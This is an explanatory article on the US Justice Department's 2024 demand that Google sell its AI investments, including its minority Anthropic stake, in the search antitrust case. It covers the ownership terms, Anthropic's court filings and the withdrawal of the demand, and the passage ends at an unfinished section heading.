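# Anthropic and the Justice Department's demand that Google sell its AI investments, 2024–2025

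## What did the Justice Department ask for, and why did it reach Anthropic?

In November 2024, as part of an antitrust case about internet search, the US Justice Department and a coalition of states asked a federal court in Washington to make Google sell its interests in artificial intelligence companies. Google held a minority stake in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude chatbot, which competes with Google's Gemini. Anthropic was not a party to the case, but it objected in February 2025. On 7 March the plaintiffs dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). The court therefore never ruled on the demand.

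### The search case

The Justice Department and 11 states filed an antitrust suit against Google under the Sherman Act on 20 October 2020. A second group of states, led by Colorado, brought a parallel suit. Judge Amit Mehta heard both, and on 5 August 2024 he ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Act, which allows a company to have a monopoly but not to win or keep one by shutting competitors out. He found violations in two American markets: general search services, meaning engines that search the whole web, and the text advertising that runs with their results.

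Google had done this through contracts. According to Mehta's later summary of his findings in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google paid browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default on their products. People search largely out of habit, so the contracts kept queries away from rival engines. Search engines also use queries to improve how they rank results, so a rival with few queries gives poorer answers, draws fewer users, earns less from advertisers and falls further behind. Mehta also found that venture capitalists had stayed away from new search companies because building and running a search engine costs so much.

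After an American court finds that a company broke the law, it decides what the company must do about it in a separate remedies phase. Each side submits a proposed final judgment, which is a draft of the order it wants the judge to enter. Mehta wrote that judges normally resolve disputes about things that have already happened, but that the parties here were asking him to "gaze into a crystal ball". The plaintiffs filed an outline of their ideas on 8 October 2024 and a full draft on 20 November. A revised draft was due the following March, with a hearing in April.

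What may such an order try to achieve? The plaintiffs listed four aims in the US Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024), filed with the November draft:

1. end the conduct by which Google had shut competitors out of the two markets;
2. make it possible for competitors to enter those markets and grow;
3. take away what Google had gained by breaking the law;
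4. keep Google from monopolising "these and related markets in the future".

The plaintiffs took their list of aims from a 2001 appeals court ruling against Microsoft, with some changes of wording. The court's second aim was to "terminate the illegal monopoly", as the Justice Department quoted it in a later brief, and its fourth was to leave no practices in place likely to result in monopolisation. The plaintiffs added the words about related markets themselves, citing two Supreme Court decisions from 1959 and 1969.

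The demand concerning AI companies depended on that addition. If selling the Anthropic shares had any use, it was to stop Google from extending its position in search to whatever came next, since the sale would not have freed any phone or browser from a default contract.

### The two paragraphs on investments

The November 2024 proposal is best known for demanding that Google sell the Chrome browser. The plaintiffs also wanted Google to stop paying for default placement, share search data with competitors, and possibly sell the Android operating system. Most of these duties were to last ten years. Paragraphs IV.F and IV.G covered investments.

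Paragraph IV.F would have given Google 30 days to disclose the interests it already owned in the companies concerned and six months to sell them, which antitrust lawyers call divestiture. Until it sold them, Google could not have used those interests to discourage competing products.

Paragraph IV.G would have barred Google from making a new investment in such a company, acquiring it or entering a partnership with it without the government's written consent. The plaintiffs' summary mentioned no such exception for shares that Google already held. If both paragraphs covered a company, Google would have had to sell its shares and could not have invested in a later funding round or begun a new collaboration unless the Justice Department agreed.

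It is harder to establish which companies the demand covered, because the plaintiffs described them in several ways. The introduction to their summary listed search rivals, potential entrants, and "rival search or search ads-related AI products". A few pages later, the last item became any "rival query-based AI product", meaning one that users put questions to. The paragraph itself was broader than either description. Its key term was "AI Product", and Anthropic told the court that the paragraph required Google to sell any interest in "any company that controls an 'AI Product'", according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025).

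That phrase includes neither "rival" nor "search." Read literally, it covers a firm that sells software for transcribing medical notes as well as one that makes a chatbot. It applies to the whole company, even if the AI product is a small part of the business, and to an interest of any size, including non-voting shares. The plaintiffs may have meant something closer to their summary, but a judge who adopted the proposal would have signed the judgment, not the summary, so a company assessing its position in November 2024 had to plan for the wider reading.

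The proposal did not name Anthropic. The next day, Bloomberg's *US Justice Department Seeks to Unwind Google's Anthropic Deal* (2024) cited anonymous people familiar with the department's thinking, who said the provision was intended to apply to the Anthropic investment. The department and Anthropic declined to comment, and Google would not discuss the specific provision. Unnamed sources are weak evidence of what the department intended, but Anthropic read the provision the same way when it went to court in February.

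### Was Anthropic a search rival?

In November 2024 Claude could not search the web. It answered from what it had learned in training and from whatever the user supplied. Anthropic added web search on 20 March 2025, four months after the proposal and two weeks after the plaintiffs had dropped the demand. The feature was at first available only to paying users in the United States, as Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) explained, and Anthropic extended it to all plans worldwide on 27 May. The software developer Simon Willison noted in a 2025 post with the same title that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already had web search, and that Claude's lack of it had been one of the main reasons to keep using other models alongside Claude.

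It is difficult to call Anthropic a search rival at the time of the proposal, because Claude could not give people today's news, a shop's opening hours or a link to a particular page. Six weeks earlier, the plaintiffs themselves had written in the US Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Remedy Framework* (2024) that artificial intelligence was "not a substitute for general search", though they expected it to become an important feature of the search industry.

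The case for treating Anthropic as a potential entrant is better. Claude answered questions asked in ordinary language, which is much of what people want from a search engine, and adding live results was an obvious next step that competitors had already taken. In September 2025 Mehta listed Claude with ChatGPT and Perplexity among the chatbots that tens of millions of people used to find information they had once used internet search to find. He added that these products were not yet close to replacing search engines. But that was his view ten months after the proposal, when Claude could already search the web. A court could have ruled either way on the facts of November 2024.

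Under the "AI Product" wording, none of this mattered, because Anthropic made Claude and Claude was an AI product. Anthropic relied on this wording to explain why the paragraph covered it, and it is the safest explanation. The summary's phrase about query-based products probably covered Anthropic too, since Claude answers queries and competes with Gemini. Only the narrowest of the plaintiffs' phrases, about AI products related to search or search advertising, left Anthropic real room to argue that it was not covered.

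The October framework gave Anthropic little clear warning. Near the end, in a list of measures for administering the judgment and preventing Google from evading it, the plaintiffs said they were considering a rule that would bar Google from owning its search competitors or having "a stake in the success" of any of them. The item appeared between staff training and a ban on retaliation, and it did not mention AI companies. A careful lawyer at a company part-owned by Google might have noted it, but a company without a search product could reasonably have thought it did not apply. Between October and November, the plaintiffs widened the rule to include potential entrants and AI companies, which brought Anthropic in.

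### Why the plaintiffs wanted the sale

Mehta had written in his 2024 ruling that the integration of generative AI was perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. The plaintiffs built on this, writing in the summary that AI products that answer queries offered the most likely long-term path for a new generation of search competitors. By this reasoning, an order that opened phones and browsers to other search engines would do little good if Google partly owned the companies best placed to benefit.

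The plaintiffs therefore objected to what they called "financial entanglements with current or future rivals". They argued that investing in potential rivals, or acquiring them, would stifle emerging competition or reduce the rivals' incentive to challenge Google. They did not explain how a minority investment would do this, and they gave no example of one that had, but the logic is easy to supply. If Anthropic took business from Google Search, Google would bear the whole loss and recover only a fraction of it through its shares, so it would prefer Anthropic to grow in some other direction. A young company that expects to need more of Google's money also has a reason not to compete with Search, which earns that money.

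The trial record included one similar finding, about Apple. Mehta had described Apple as a fierce potential competitor in search that stayed out of the market because of the large share of revenue it received from Google. But Google paid Apple for the default position on Apple's devices, and Apple stood to lose that income by promoting its own search engine. Shares carry no such condition, and they gain value when the company does well, in search or anywhere else. Whether Google could have held Anthropic back therefore depends on how much influence came with the stake, and the shares were non-voting.

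The request was also legally difficult because Google had broken the law through distribution contracts, while the plaintiffs wanted an order about shareholdings. According to Mehta, no witness at the liability trial had testified that generative AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on those products. In February, Anthropic complained that Google's AI investments "were never part of this case", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*.

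The plaintiffs had prepared their answer in the October framework, which cited Supreme Court decisions allowing a remedy to go beyond the proven violation. In one of them, the Court reasoned that a judge may block untried ways of reaching an unlawful end as well as the one already used. If Google could no longer buy default placement, it might protect its monopoly by buying stakes in its challengers, and on this view the court could prevent that in advance. The principle is well established, but it sets no standard for how likely the new conduct must be before a court may prohibit it. In November 2024, the plaintiffs had offered a plausible argument about AI investments but little evidence.

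### Google's reply

Google responded the day after the filing with a blog post, *DOJ’s staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America’s global technological leadership*. It objected mainly to the proposal's scope. Google wrote that the case concerned search distribution agreements with Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers, and that the department could have proposed remedies for those but instead went "miles beyond the Court's decision".

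Google's only comment on AI in its post was that the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence". This was one of six items in a list, and it gave no figures and did not mention Anthropic. The wording is ambiguous, since it could equally mean Google's spending on its own models or its stakes in other companies. Other parts of the proposal also affected Google's AI work, including a duty to let publishers keep their content out of model training. But Google pointed to the post when Bloomberg asked about the investment provision, so it evidently meant the complaint to cover both kinds of investment.

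The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the ban on acquiring query-based AI products would cut off an important source of investment for young AI companies. It also objected to the publishers' opt-out, which would have bound Google but none of its competitors (ITIF, 2024).

This objection has some force, given Mehta's finding that investors had avoided new search companies. If AI companies were the most likely challengers to Google, an order that removed one of their large funders could weaken the competition it was meant to protect. But Google was not the only source of such money. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, compared with the $2 billion Google had pledged in 2023.

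## How much of Anthropic did Google own, and what influence did that give it?

When the plaintiffs asked for the sale in November 2024, the public knew roughly how much money Google had put into Anthropic but not what share of the company it had received. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, put Google's reported investments at $2.55 billion. *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025), a New York Times article by Cade Metz, Nico Grant and David McCabe, revealed the percentage in March 2025, within a week of the plaintiffs' withdrawal of their request.

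### The figures in the court papers

The reporters had obtained filings that Anthropic submitted in the search case. Google owned 14% of Anthropic at that time and could own at most 15%. It had no votes, no seat on the board and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Data Center Dynamics, summarising the article, added that Google had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds. Google was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares.

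Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* traced the ceiling on Google's stake to a 2023 agreement and presented the September payment as enough to reach it. The figures roughly fit, since Anthropic had just raised money at a $61.5 billion valuation and $750 million is 1.2% of that. But the note might convert at a different price, and any sale of new shares to other investors would reduce Google's percentage in the meantime.

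The public copies of the filings did not show these numbers. In *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that Anthropic's lawyers "decided to send the unredacted version" to The Times. It would be unusual for lawyers to share a figure their client had kept secret, and the claim is best treated as Siegler's account. In their opening paragraphs, the reporters wrote only that The Times had recently obtained the documents, and Data Center Dynamics wrote that the paper had seen them. Anthropic did have some reason to want the terms known, since a capped stake without voting rights helped its argument against a forced sale.

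### What a non-voting share carries

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, Google had no voting rights in Anthropic, so it could not elect or remove directors or help to block a merger. It still benefited as much as any other holder when the company's value rose. Siegler put the stake at about $8.6 billion in March 2025, nearly three times what Google had paid.

Anthropic set out the current terms of these shares in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing on the stock market. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public but no vote except where the law requires one. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each. On those terms, a court-ordered sale would give the buyer votes that the partner didn't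 have. Google's shares may have had different terms in 2024, when Anthropic was still private.

A vote in Anthropic also gives an investor less power than a vote in most companies. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board. Even an outside investor with 14% of the ordinary votes could not have taken control. Google's lack of votes is therefore weaker evidence that it had little influence than it would be at most other companies.

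The newspaper summaries also left out Google's right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. The two companies agreed to this in a side letter signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The published decision lists two further rights in the letter, but both are completely blacked out.

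### Influence without votes

Google also rented computing capacity to Anthropic, including access to TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and sold access to Claude through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing. A supplier can delay new capacity or charge more at renewal, and a company that needs the next contract may avoid annoying its supplier even without being asked.

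Google's 14% stake also gave it a financial interest in where Anthropic grew. If Claude took business worth $1 billion from Google Search, Google would recover only about $140 million through its shares, whereas it would gain that amount and lose nothing if the business came from OpenAI. The stake could also weaken Google's incentive to compete with Claude, because Google would lose slightly less when a customer left Gemini for Claude than for ChatGPT. This effect is small at 14%, but it does not depend on votes or on any contact between the companies.

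Anthropic's relationship with Amazon was the best evidence that it did not depend on Google. On 22 November 2024, two days after the plaintiffs filed their proposal, Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment, bringing its total to $8 billion, more than twice Google's. Amazon's shares were also non-voting, according to press reports that the FTC staff cited. Amazon was Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner", as Data Center Dynamics reported, and was building a cluster of hundreds of thousands of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's exclusive use.

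Amazon invested more than Google but did not necessarily get a larger percentage of Anthropic, because it invested later, when the shares cost more. Amazon had still not disclosed its percentage in mid-2026, when Fortune (2026) cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon limited Google's influence mainly by giving Anthropic an alternative. If Google had pressed too hard, Anthropic could have moved work to Amazon, which was already the larger supplier and had good reason to welcome it. Amazon was not a defendant in the search case, so the November 2024 proposal would have removed Google as an investor and left Amazon in place.

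### The UK decision

The CMA came across the side letter in April 2024 while reviewing Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. In September it decided that Amazon's partnership did not count as a merger under UK law (*CMA clears Amazon's partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review*, by CRA, a consultancy that had advised Amazon). The CMA formally opened its Google inquiry on 24 October and announced its decision on 19 November, the day before the plaintiffs in Washington asked for the sale.

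The CMA may review a deal only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", meaning an ability to affect the other company's commercial policy, and an investor can have it without any voting rights. Under the guidance that the CMA applied, this influence can come from financial dependence or supply contracts, among other things. The CMA also considers whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects conflict with the investor. The Justice Department had a very similar concern about Google's stakes in possible search rivals.

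The CMA found that Google did not have material influence. It accepted that consultation rights could contribute to influence, but other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want what Google wanted. Google's notes would convert only into non-voting shares, so converting them would not give it a vote. Anthropic bought computing from both Amazon and Google, sold its models directly and through Amazon as well as through Vertex AI, and kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. The CMA also read a large volume of the companies' internal documents, which showed a lot of contact, mostly technical, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy.

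This is better evidence than anything the plaintiffs had offered, because it concerns how the two companies behaved and comes from an agency that could demand their documents. But the CMA decided only that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition. The documents also date from before Claude had web search, when Anthropic had not yet tried to do what Google would most have wanted to discourage. The lack of conflict in the record is less reassuring because the companies had little reason to clash.

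Anthropic welcomed the decision and described itself as "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

### The FTC staff report

The FTC had begun its study in January 2024, using its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. The study covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the Commission released the staff's findings on 17 January 2025.

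The staff described what the investors received besides shares. Across the three partnerships, the terms included shares of revenue, consultation rights, and access to financial and performance data about the developers' models. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. The staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it could reduce the amount an investor stood to lose. They identified three things to watch:

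- whether the partnerships would affect other developers' access to computing and engineers;
- whether contracts and technical barriers would make it harder for a developer to change its cloud supplier;
- whether investors would use the information they received to build competing products.

The third point matters most for the argument about Google, because Google makes Gemini and could learn from a competitor's figures without having any say in that competitor's decisions. The CMA's test was about influence over Anthropic, so it would not cover this.

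However, the FTC staff combined or anonymised much of the confidential material. A sentence about "at least one partnership" may describe Microsoft and OpenAI's, which was by far the largest, so readers cannot assume it applies to Google. The staff also wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. The report therefore gives reasons to investigate such partnerships, but it does not support a finding against Google's partnership with Anthropic.

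The Commission was also divided over the report. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair a few days later, partly agreed and partly dissented in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the new administration was still uncertain.

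### The stake in 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its filings made the holdings public. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Google owned 13.4% after the listing. That stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The 14% figure that writers were still quoting in 2026, as Gruber (2026) did in May, is out of date.

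Google's percentage stake had hardly changed, although it had invested far more. At the time of the listing, it paid $10 billion for new non-voting shares, which came to only 0.9% of the company. A limit on its ownership still applied in some form. Before the final price was set, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that if the full purchase would take Google over a contractual threshold, the agreement provided for Google to buy fewer shares, with a note covering the remainder.

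The 2025 and 2026 percentages may also use different bases. The 13.4% figure is based on shares that exist now. Cape Fear Advisors added the shares that Anthropic may issue to employees, noteholders and others, for a total of 18.1 billion. Google's present holding would be just under 10% of that total. Amazon had 14.6% after the listing and would have 23.6% if all its notes were converted into shares, but an ownership cap prevents it from converting them all at once.

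Google has promised more money, up to $40 billion in all according to the financial site Parameter, but much of it is conditional. Contracts filed with the prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The targets are secret. A plain revenue target would reward Anthropic for growing in any market, including search, so it would not restrain competition in the way the plaintiffs feared. Google's $10 billion share purchase would reduce what Anthropic can draw from the financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

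The computing contracts are larger than the investment. The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026) that Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an amended filing a week later raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about three times the maximum Google has promised to invest. Anthropic also leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for about $125 billion over five years to get more TPU capacity.

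Anthropic still uses suppliers other than Google, as it did when that arrangement reassured the CMA in 2024, but on a much larger scale. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and it plans to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary for access to Nvidia chips. But a minimum payment to Google that lasts until 2033 is the kind of switching cost the FTC staff had described, because Anthropic can add suppliers but would still owe that money if it left Google. Google also faces a risk, because it can collect the full amount only if Anthropic grows enough to pay.

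## What did Anthropic tell the court, and how strong was its case?

Anthropic objected on 14 February 2025, twelve weeks after the plaintiffs asked for the sale. It told Judge Mehta that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value, make it harder for the company to raise money and help larger competitors, including Google itself. Parts of this argument are persuasive, but most of it is predictions about Anthropic's own finances, which the plaintiffs said they had no time to check.

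### What Anthropic asked for

The docket for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) lists Anthropic's request as a motion to participate as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court. An amicus is an outsider to the case who normally gives the judge arguments but no evidence. Anthropic asked to submit sworn witness statements as well as a written argument, and it attached a declaration by Tom Brown, one of its co-founders.

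According to Thurrott, Brown wrote that Anthropic would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* called Brown Anthropic's chief executive, but Dario Amodei held that job.

Siegler was right that Anthropic's law firm sent the unredacted filings to The New York Times. The newspaper, which had argued for more public access to the case, confirmed it in *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic*.

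Anthropic asked for the same terms Apple had obtained a few weeks earlier, which allowed Apple to submit affidavits and a written argument. Apple stood to lose more than $20 billion a year in payments from Google. On 23 December 2024, Apple asked to intervene, which would have let it present live witnesses and cross-examine those called by others. Mehta refused on 27 January but allowed the written submissions. Apple appealed two days later, and MediaPost reported that Anthropic would also seek to intervene if Apple won its appeal.

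### The argument

Anthropic's case against the sale had four steps:

1. Google would have to sell quickly, which could depress Anthropic's market value.
2. A lower value would make it harder for Anthropic to raise the capital that funded its operations.
3. With less capital, Anthropic would struggle to develop new products and keep up in "the tight race at the AI frontier".
4. OpenAI, Meta and Google's Gemini would receive an "unjustified windfall".

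The remedy would therefore create "the very injury to competition" that the plaintiffs wanted to cure. *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*, by the law firm Mintz, quotes that phrase but attributes it only to an AI company in which Google invests. Anthropic also pointed to the limits on Google's stake and said that Google had no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products.

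Anthropic had money at stake in every step of its argument. A lower valuation would have reduced the wealth of founders and employees who owned shares, presumably including Brown, and made new capital more expensive. The argument could still be right, but given that interest, a judge would have wanted figures, or a witness with nothing to gain, before relying on a prediction of grievous harm.

### Who would have bought the shares?

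Google would have had six months to sell a stake that was worth about $8.6 billion in March 2025, more than Amazon's total investment in Anthropic.

Anthropic was not yet publicly traded, so Google could not have sold its shares gradually on the stock market and would have needed a few very large buyers. Amazon could afford the shares, but it was already Anthropic's biggest investor and main cloud supplier, and competition regulators would probably have examined the purchase. Microsoft and Meta also had the money, but they competed with Anthropic or backed a company that did. The most likely buyers were investment funds, sovereign wealth funds and Anthropic's existing shareholders. They would all have known that Google had a deadline to sell, and could have held out for a lower price.

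A deadline does less damage, though, when many investors want the asset, as they did with Anthropic. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors. It received about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost it $500 million, and Anthropic still raised another $4 billion from Amazon that November. The comparison is imperfect because Google's stake was more than six times as large as FTX's, but it shows that a seller under pressure had found buyers for Anthropic's shares.

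Google would also have had more than six months to sell in practice. The six months would have started only after Mehta entered a judgment, the hearing was not until April, and an appeal might have delayed the sale further. Google could have begun looking for buyers in the meantime.

Some discount was therefore likely, though a collapse was unlikely. If buyers had insisted on paying 20% less, Google would have received about $6.9 billion and borne the whole loss of about $1.7 billion. Anthropic would have suffered only if new investors had treated the discounted price as a sign of what the whole company was worth. Experienced investors know that a seller under a court order accepts less, so they might have ignored much of the discount.

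Anthropic's objection to a "forced, expedited sale" also depended heavily on speed, which Mehta could have addressed by allowing two years instead of six months. A longer deadline would have prolonged the uncertainty but weakened the buyers' bargaining position. The argument about price therefore supports a slower sale better than it supports no sale at all.

### Would Anthropic have run short of money?

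A lower valuation makes capital more expensive but not necessarily unavailable. To raise $3 billion at its March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, Anthropic would have to give new investors about 4.7% of the company. After a 20% fall, to $49.2 billion, it would have to give them about 5.7%. Existing shareholders would own slightly less, but Anthropic would have the same $3 billion to spend.

Anthropic's better argument was that Google's sale would compete with Anthropic's own fundraising. Anthropic gets the money when an investor buys new shares from it, but not when the investor buys shares Google already owns. A fund with $1 billion to put into Anthropic might well have preferred Google's shares at a discount, leaving fewer buyers for new shares until Google had finished selling. Anthropic needed new capital to fund its operations, so a few months of difficult fundraising could have delayed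 the training of a model.

The proposal would also have stopped Google from investing again without the government's consent. Anthropic could have lost the investment that would take Google from 14% to its 15% ceiling, worth about $615 million at the March valuation. Once at the ceiling, Google could stay there by buying 15% of each new issue of shares, so other investors would have had to supply the remaining 85% even without the proposal. Google could lend more through convertible notes, but Amazon's $8 billion suggests that Anthropic could have replaced Google as an investor in early 2025.

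By 2026 Google had promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, which few other companies could have matched. Nobody could have shown that in February 2025, but Anthropic was right that losing access to Google's money might matter a great deal.

Computing was harder to replace. Anthropic told the court that it had "committed extensively" to chips made by Google and Amazon. It used Google's cloud for some of its training and to run its models, though it had talked more publicly about its work with Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Google Plans To Invest More In Anthropic*. The proposed limit on new partnerships might have delayed an expansion of its computing contracts, though Google selling its stake would not have cancelled the existing ones. Whatever happened to its share price, Anthropic could not have solved that problem by finding another investor, because moving work from one company's chips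 to another's takes time and engineers.

### Who would have gained?

If Anthropic had fallen behind, its competitors would have gained customers. But American antitrust law aims to protect competition, and harm to one competitor doesn't always harm competition. The plaintiffs wanted Google Search to have more challengers, and OpenAI was already one, since ChatGPT could search the web. A stronger OpenAI might have threatened Google more, so a gain for OpenAI would not have defeated the purpose of the remedy. The same is true of Meta, to the extent that its AI products competed with search.

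Gemini is the serious example, because punishing Google for its monopoly would make little sense if it left Google's own chatbot with a weaker competitor. Google would also have received billions of dollars in cash, although it was never short of money for Gemini. But the effect on Gemini depends on the earlier steps in Anthropic's argument. If other investors had bought the shares at a modest discount and Anthropic had kept raising money, Gemini would have gained very little. Without a stake that offset a little of its loss when a customer chose Claude, Google might also have competed harder, which would have hurt Anthropic but helped people who use chatbots.

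It is unclear whether a sale would have made Anthropic more independent. It would have ended Google's share in Anthropic's profits and probably the right to be consulted that came with the partnership. Anthropic might then have had one less reason to stay out of search. But the buyer might have caused more trouble than Google by seeking votes, a board seat or a quick profit. If Amazon had bought the shares, Anthropic would have depended more on a single company for both money and computing.

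Google would also have kept its influence as a supplier of computing after the sale. On balance, the sale would have made Anthropic somewhat more independent of Google, but only if the stake went to a range of investors. Mehta could have achieved much of the same benefit by ordering Google to give up its consultation rights and its access to Anthropic's confidential information. That order would have removed the influence that worried the plaintiffs most, without exposing Anthropic to losses from a sale.

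### The plaintiffs' reply

On 28 February, the plaintiffs opposed Brown's declaration but did not object to an ordinary amicus brief. Because Anthropic wanted to add evidence, they called its motion "a de facto request for leave to intervene", according to MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention in Google search monopoly* (2025). According to Foretek's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic's Amicus Bid In Google Search Case* (2025), they complained that Anthropic was seeking an intervenor's privileges without formally intervening.

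The label mattered because an outsider who wants to intervene in a federal case must ask promptly, and usually cannot intervene if an existing party already represents its interests adequately. The plaintiffs said that Anthropic had asked too late and that Google adequately represented its interests.

The plaintiffs had a good point about timing, though they overstated it. They said Anthropic had been on notice since October 2024, but their outline of that month gave it little clear warning. The November proposal did give clear warning, and Anthropic still took 86 days to file after it, compared with Apple's 33. Anthropic may have been waiting for Mehta to rule on Apple's motion, since it filed 18 days after he did, but the delay left the plaintiffs with little time.

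The plaintiffs said they would need to question Brown under oath and obtain more documents from Anthropic, and that neither was practical before the hearing on 21 April. Two months is enough to question one witness. Mehta had also shown that outside companies could move quickly when he gave OpenAI five days in December to produce agreements that Google wanted. The documents were the bigger problem, because to test a claim of grievous harm the plaintiffs would have wanted Anthropic's financial forecasts and its discussions with investors, and needed time to read them before questioning Brown.

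Their offer to accept a brief was of limited use to Anthropic. Anthropic could have used a brief to argue that the remedy went beyond the law because the case had never concerned AI investments. But a brief cannot prove a factual claim, such as that a sale would lower a company's value. Anthropic's main claims were factual, so it needed the declaration to support them.

The plaintiffs' argument that Google adequately represented Anthropic was weaker. Both companies wanted to avoid a sale at a low price. But Google was unlikely to tell the judge that selling the shares would unfairly help Gemini, and it might have given up its AI investments to keep Chrome. MLex reported that Google took no position on Anthropic's motion, which gives little reason to think it was protecting Anthropic's interests.

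### What the judge refused

Anthropic filed its answer to these objections on 7 March, the day the plaintiffs withdrew the demand for a sale. Two days later, Mehta told Anthropic's lawyers to attend the next day's hearing and discuss the motion. Anthropic did not withdraw it. The company said it still needed to take part, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention in US DOJ's Google search case still needed, company says*.

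By then the dispute was about the advance-notice rule that the plaintiffs had proposed instead. On 19 March the plaintiffs said the motion was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. They dismissed Anthropic's expectation of more money from Google as a "highly speculative and generalized hope", according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025).

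Mehta denied the motion on 3 April. He wrote that neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest in Anthropic again, and that the harm Anthropic feared "may therefore never come to pass", according to MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025). Anthropic's own filings did mention another $750 million from Google in September, but the companies had agreed to that payment in 2023, according to a passage from The Times reproduced in climateerinvest's *"Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic" (plus some antitrust stuff)* (2025). Mehta may have regarded the payment as an old commitment and not one of the new investments that the notice rule concerned.

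MLex's headline, like the plaintiffs, described Anthropic's motion as a request to intervene. Formally, Mehta denied Anthropic leave to participate as an amicus on the terms it had requested, which included witness declarations. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported that Anthropic was concerned about the notice provision. Mehta did not decide whether a forced sale would have lowered Anthropic's value or helped its competitors, because the plaintiffs were no longer asking for one.

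Apple did better than Anthropic, although Mehta had also denied its motion. The March proposal still threatened Google's payments to Apple, and according to the docket, Apple filed an affidavit from one of its executives, John Giannandrea, during the hearing. Anthropic had only the amicus brief it filed with two other organisations in May.

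## Why was the demand dropped, and what became of the rule that replaced it?

On 7 March 2025 the plaintiffs filed the revised draft that the court's schedule required, and no longer asked for Google to sell its AI investments. They explained in the US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing indicated a risk that banning such investments "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". They still worried that Google might use its money to influence AI companies, so they asked for advance notice of future deals instead.

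### The plaintiffs' reason

The evidence came from discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from outside companies. Discovery on remedies ran from September 2024 to 9 April 2025. The plaintiffs wrote the November 2024 proposal about two months in and had over three more months of material by March, so they may well have learned something new about how AI companies raise money.

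The plaintiffs did not describe that evidence, name its source or explain what the consequences might be. The phrase "unintended consequences" gives little information, because they also used it to explain changes to the ban on search payments and to the rules against Google favouring its own products. They claimed only "a risk", which is enough reason to drop a request but doesn't show that a sale would have done harm.

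The plaintiffs' later arguments also fit poorly with this reason. In May, they told Mehta that AI companies had plenty of money from investors other than Google. If so, losing Google as an investor should not have hurt those companies much. The plaintiffs may have feared something else, such as a low sale price or the loss of computing partnerships, but they did not say so.

### Did Anthropic or Google change their minds?

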